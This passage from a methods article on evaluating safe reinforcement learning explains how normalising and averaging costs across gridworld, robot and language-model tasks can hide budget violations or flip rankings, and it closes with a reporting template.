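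Dividing average costs by the budget makes it easier to compare results across tasks with very different budgets. Li and colleagues' budgets range from 0.1 for driving to 40 for a robot that presses buttons. PbCRL's average costs are between 0.7 and just under 1 times the budget on all eight driving and robot tasks, while PPO-BT's are between 0.98 and 1.35 times the budget on the six robot tasks.

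Comparing scores across tasks assumes that every budget is equally well chosen. An agent that scores 1 can be safe on one task and dangerous on another if the second budget is too generous. The size of the score also loses its meaning when the budget is zero, because it then depends on the choice of $\epsilon$. An agent with a cost of 1 scores 11 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and 101 if $\epsilon$ is 0.01, although both scores correctly show that the agent is over budget.

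If the highest observed return came from an unsafe episode, it may be impossible for any agent to score 1 on the return scale while staying within budget. A low score could then reflect a strict budget as much as a poor method.

Averaging normalised costs across tasks can hide violations on individual ones. Gong and colleagues compared eight methods on 38 tasks, with three budgets and three seeds for each. BC-Safe, which imitates only the safe recorded episodes, had average costs of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.58 in the three groups of tasks, but it exceeded the limit on several individual tasks. CDT had an average cost of 0.80 on the driving tasks, but two high-reward tasks on which it exceeded the limit raised its average return.

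Averaging normalised costs over several budgets also gives extra weight to the strict ones. With budgets of 20, 40 and 80, exceeding each by 10 adds 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the respective normalised costs. Evaluators may want this weighting, but they should choose it deliberately.

### Dividing by the best possible result

In a gridworld, the evaluator can divide an agent's return by the best return available at the same cost. This measures the method's shortfall directly, without penalising it for a task on which acting safely lowers the achievable return. The score still depends on which return counts as zero. On the shortcut board, an agent with a cost of 1 and a return of 33 has 92 per cent of the best possible return at that cost, 36. If zero is set at the safe route's return of 30, the agent scores only 50 per cent, because it gained three of the six points that taking the risk could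 add.

Some larger tasks also have a computable optimum, as in SafeOR-Gym. Ramanujam and colleagues count an algorithm as reasonably successful if its reward is within 35 per cent of the solver's optimum and its violation cost is below 25. P3O met the cost limit on three tasks but missed the reward threshold on all three, which a count of safe results would not show.

The agent and the solver face somewhat different problems. An agent that uses its allowance of 25 could beat an optimum that permits no violations, so solving the problem with the same allowance would give a fairer reference. On a task with random machine failures, the solver also knows in advance when the machines will fail, so no real agent could be expected to reach that optimum.

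For most robot and language tasks, nobody knows the true frontier. The best results from all the tested methods can serve as a substitute, but adding a stronger method lowers the other methods' scores. A gridworld score of 0.9 against the exact optimum and a robot score of 0.9 against the best known agent therefore shouldn't be averaged together.

### How one average can favour either method

Consider two invented methods, P and Q, each tested on one control task and one language task.

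| | Control: return | Control: cost | Language: helpfulness | Language: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 100 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| P | 80 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Q | 60 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The evaluator divides each agent's performance and cost by those of the unconstrained agent, then subtracts the second ratio from the first. P scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 in continuous control and 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62 in the language task.

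| Weight on cost | Control: P | Control: Q | Language: P | Language: Q | Average: P | Average: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Q has the higher average when cost is given full weight, but P does when that weight is halved. The two methods tie at a weight of about 0.81, and the results don't show whether the right weight is above or below that value.

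P is better in control and Q is better in the language task at either weight, but neither average shows this. Which method has the higher average depends on the size of each lead and the number of tasks in each domain. At full weight, P would overtake Q if control tasks with the same results as this one made up more than 70 per cent of the suite.

The zero point of the helpfulness score can also change which method ranks first. Suppose a model that refuses everything still scores 0.40, perhaps because the judge gives credit for politeness. If the evaluator treats 0.40 as zero, P keeps 75 per cent of the unconstrained model's helpfulness and Q keeps 50 per cent. At full weight on cost, P's average becomes 0.525 and Q's 0.475, so P now leads.

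With a harm budget of 5 per cent, P fails the language task because its harm rate is 6 per cent. Averaging normalised costs across tasks could hide this failure. With a control budget of 25, P's normalised costs are 20/25 = 0.8 in the robot task and 0.06/0.05 = 1.2 in the language task. Their average is exactly 1, so P would count as safe overall, even though its unused budget in the robot task does nothing for the people who receive its harmful replies.

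### Alternatives to a single average

A separate trade-off curve for each domain preserves the most information. Readers can apply their own budget to each curve and see whether a method's advantage holds across domains. Averaging would hide differences even among robots, as GUARD's results show. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms, while methods that correct unsafe actions before the robot takes them did well on both reward and safety. With legged robots, the correcting methods struggled to stay safe, particularly on the four-legged Ant.

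Pooling can change the overall conclusion. In one part of the paper, Zhao and colleagues rate the correcting methods as better at reducing cost than CPO and Lagrangian methods. In another part, Lagrangian methods rank first for safety and the correcting methods last in a comparison of averages on four selected tasks.

Ranks avoid the problem of units because they use only the order of the methods. In the P and Q example, ranking methods by performance among those within budget puts P first in control and Q first in the language task, so they tie on average rank. But ranks don't reflect the size of each lead, and adding another method can change them. They also don't show whether a gap is large or well within the variation between seeds.

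If we count wins only among the methods that stay within budget, as CRAX does, P and Q get one each. This count is easy to understand and never lets a safe result in one domain offset a violation in another. The evaluator should count wins separately for each domain, since eight robot tasks would otherwise outweigh one language task, and should also require a minimum level of performance for a win.

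The best way to compare the price of safety is to measure performance lost at matched relative risk. The evaluator picks the same fraction of the unconstrained agent's cost in each domain and compares the methods there. At 20 per cent, the targets are a cost of 20 in control and a harm rate of 4 per cent in the language task. P already has a cost of 20 in control, but the other three results require more training runs. Suppose these runs give the following:

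| Method | Control: return at cost 20 | Performance lost | Language: helpfulness at 4% harm | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20% | 0.51 | 15% |
| Q | 74 | 26% | 0.53 | 12% |

This comparison separates how good each method is from how cautious its original settings were. At the same level of risk, Q loses less return in continuous control than its first result suggested, but P is still better there. The comparison doesn't show that a cost of 20 and a harm rate of 4 per cent are equally serious. Its targets also depend on the unconstrained agent used as the reference, so they are too easy if that agent has an unusually high cost.

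Per-domain curves with real budgets are more useful than any of these summaries for choosing a method to deploy. Matched relative risk is better for checking whether a method's advantage carries over to a new domain. An evaluator who still publishes a single score should also report the weight at which the ranking changes.

### A reporting template

The template below covers what readers need to check a comparison and to repeat it with their own budgets.

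| Item | Gridworld | Continuous control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the method | Defining parts; base algorithm | The same, plus every change from the gridworld version | The same, plus the scorer used in training |
| Performance metric | Return; hidden score if there is one | Return | Helpfulness and over-refusal on harmless prompts |
| Safety metric | Exact mean cost, violation rate and CVaR, with α defined | Mean cost, violation rate and CVaR; episode length | Harm rate, with the judge's error rates; CVaR if the judge scores severity |
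| Budget | Below the cost of the best reward-only policy | Below the cost of the reward-only agents | Separate limits on harm and over-refusal |
| Sweep | Every setting tried, with the cost attained | The same, including matched fractions of the reference cost | The same, with the helpfulness score at each harm rate |
| Seeds | Training runs per setting | Training runs and test episodes per run; share of runs over budget | Training runs, prompts and responses per prompt |
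| Tuning | Number of trials, ranges and selection rule | The same for every method | The same, with separate prompts for tuning and testing |
| Reference agents | Exact optimum at each budget | At least two reward-only algorithms; an agent that does nothing | Starting model; model trained only for helpfulness; model that always refuses |
| Raw values | Return and cost for each run | Return and cost for each run and episode | Scores and labels for each response |
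| Curve | Return against cost, with the exact frontier | Return against cost, with the budget marked | Helpfulness against harm, with over-refusal beside it |

Raw values matter most, because readers can calculate any of the normalised scores from them but often can't recover the raw values from a normalised score. Under GUARD's cap, for example, a return equal to TRPO's and one twice as high get the same score.

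If a method has no version for one domain, the evaluator should leave that domain's column blank and not average the method's scores over the other two. That average would not be comparable with another method's average over all three, and the missing domain may be the one where the method fails.
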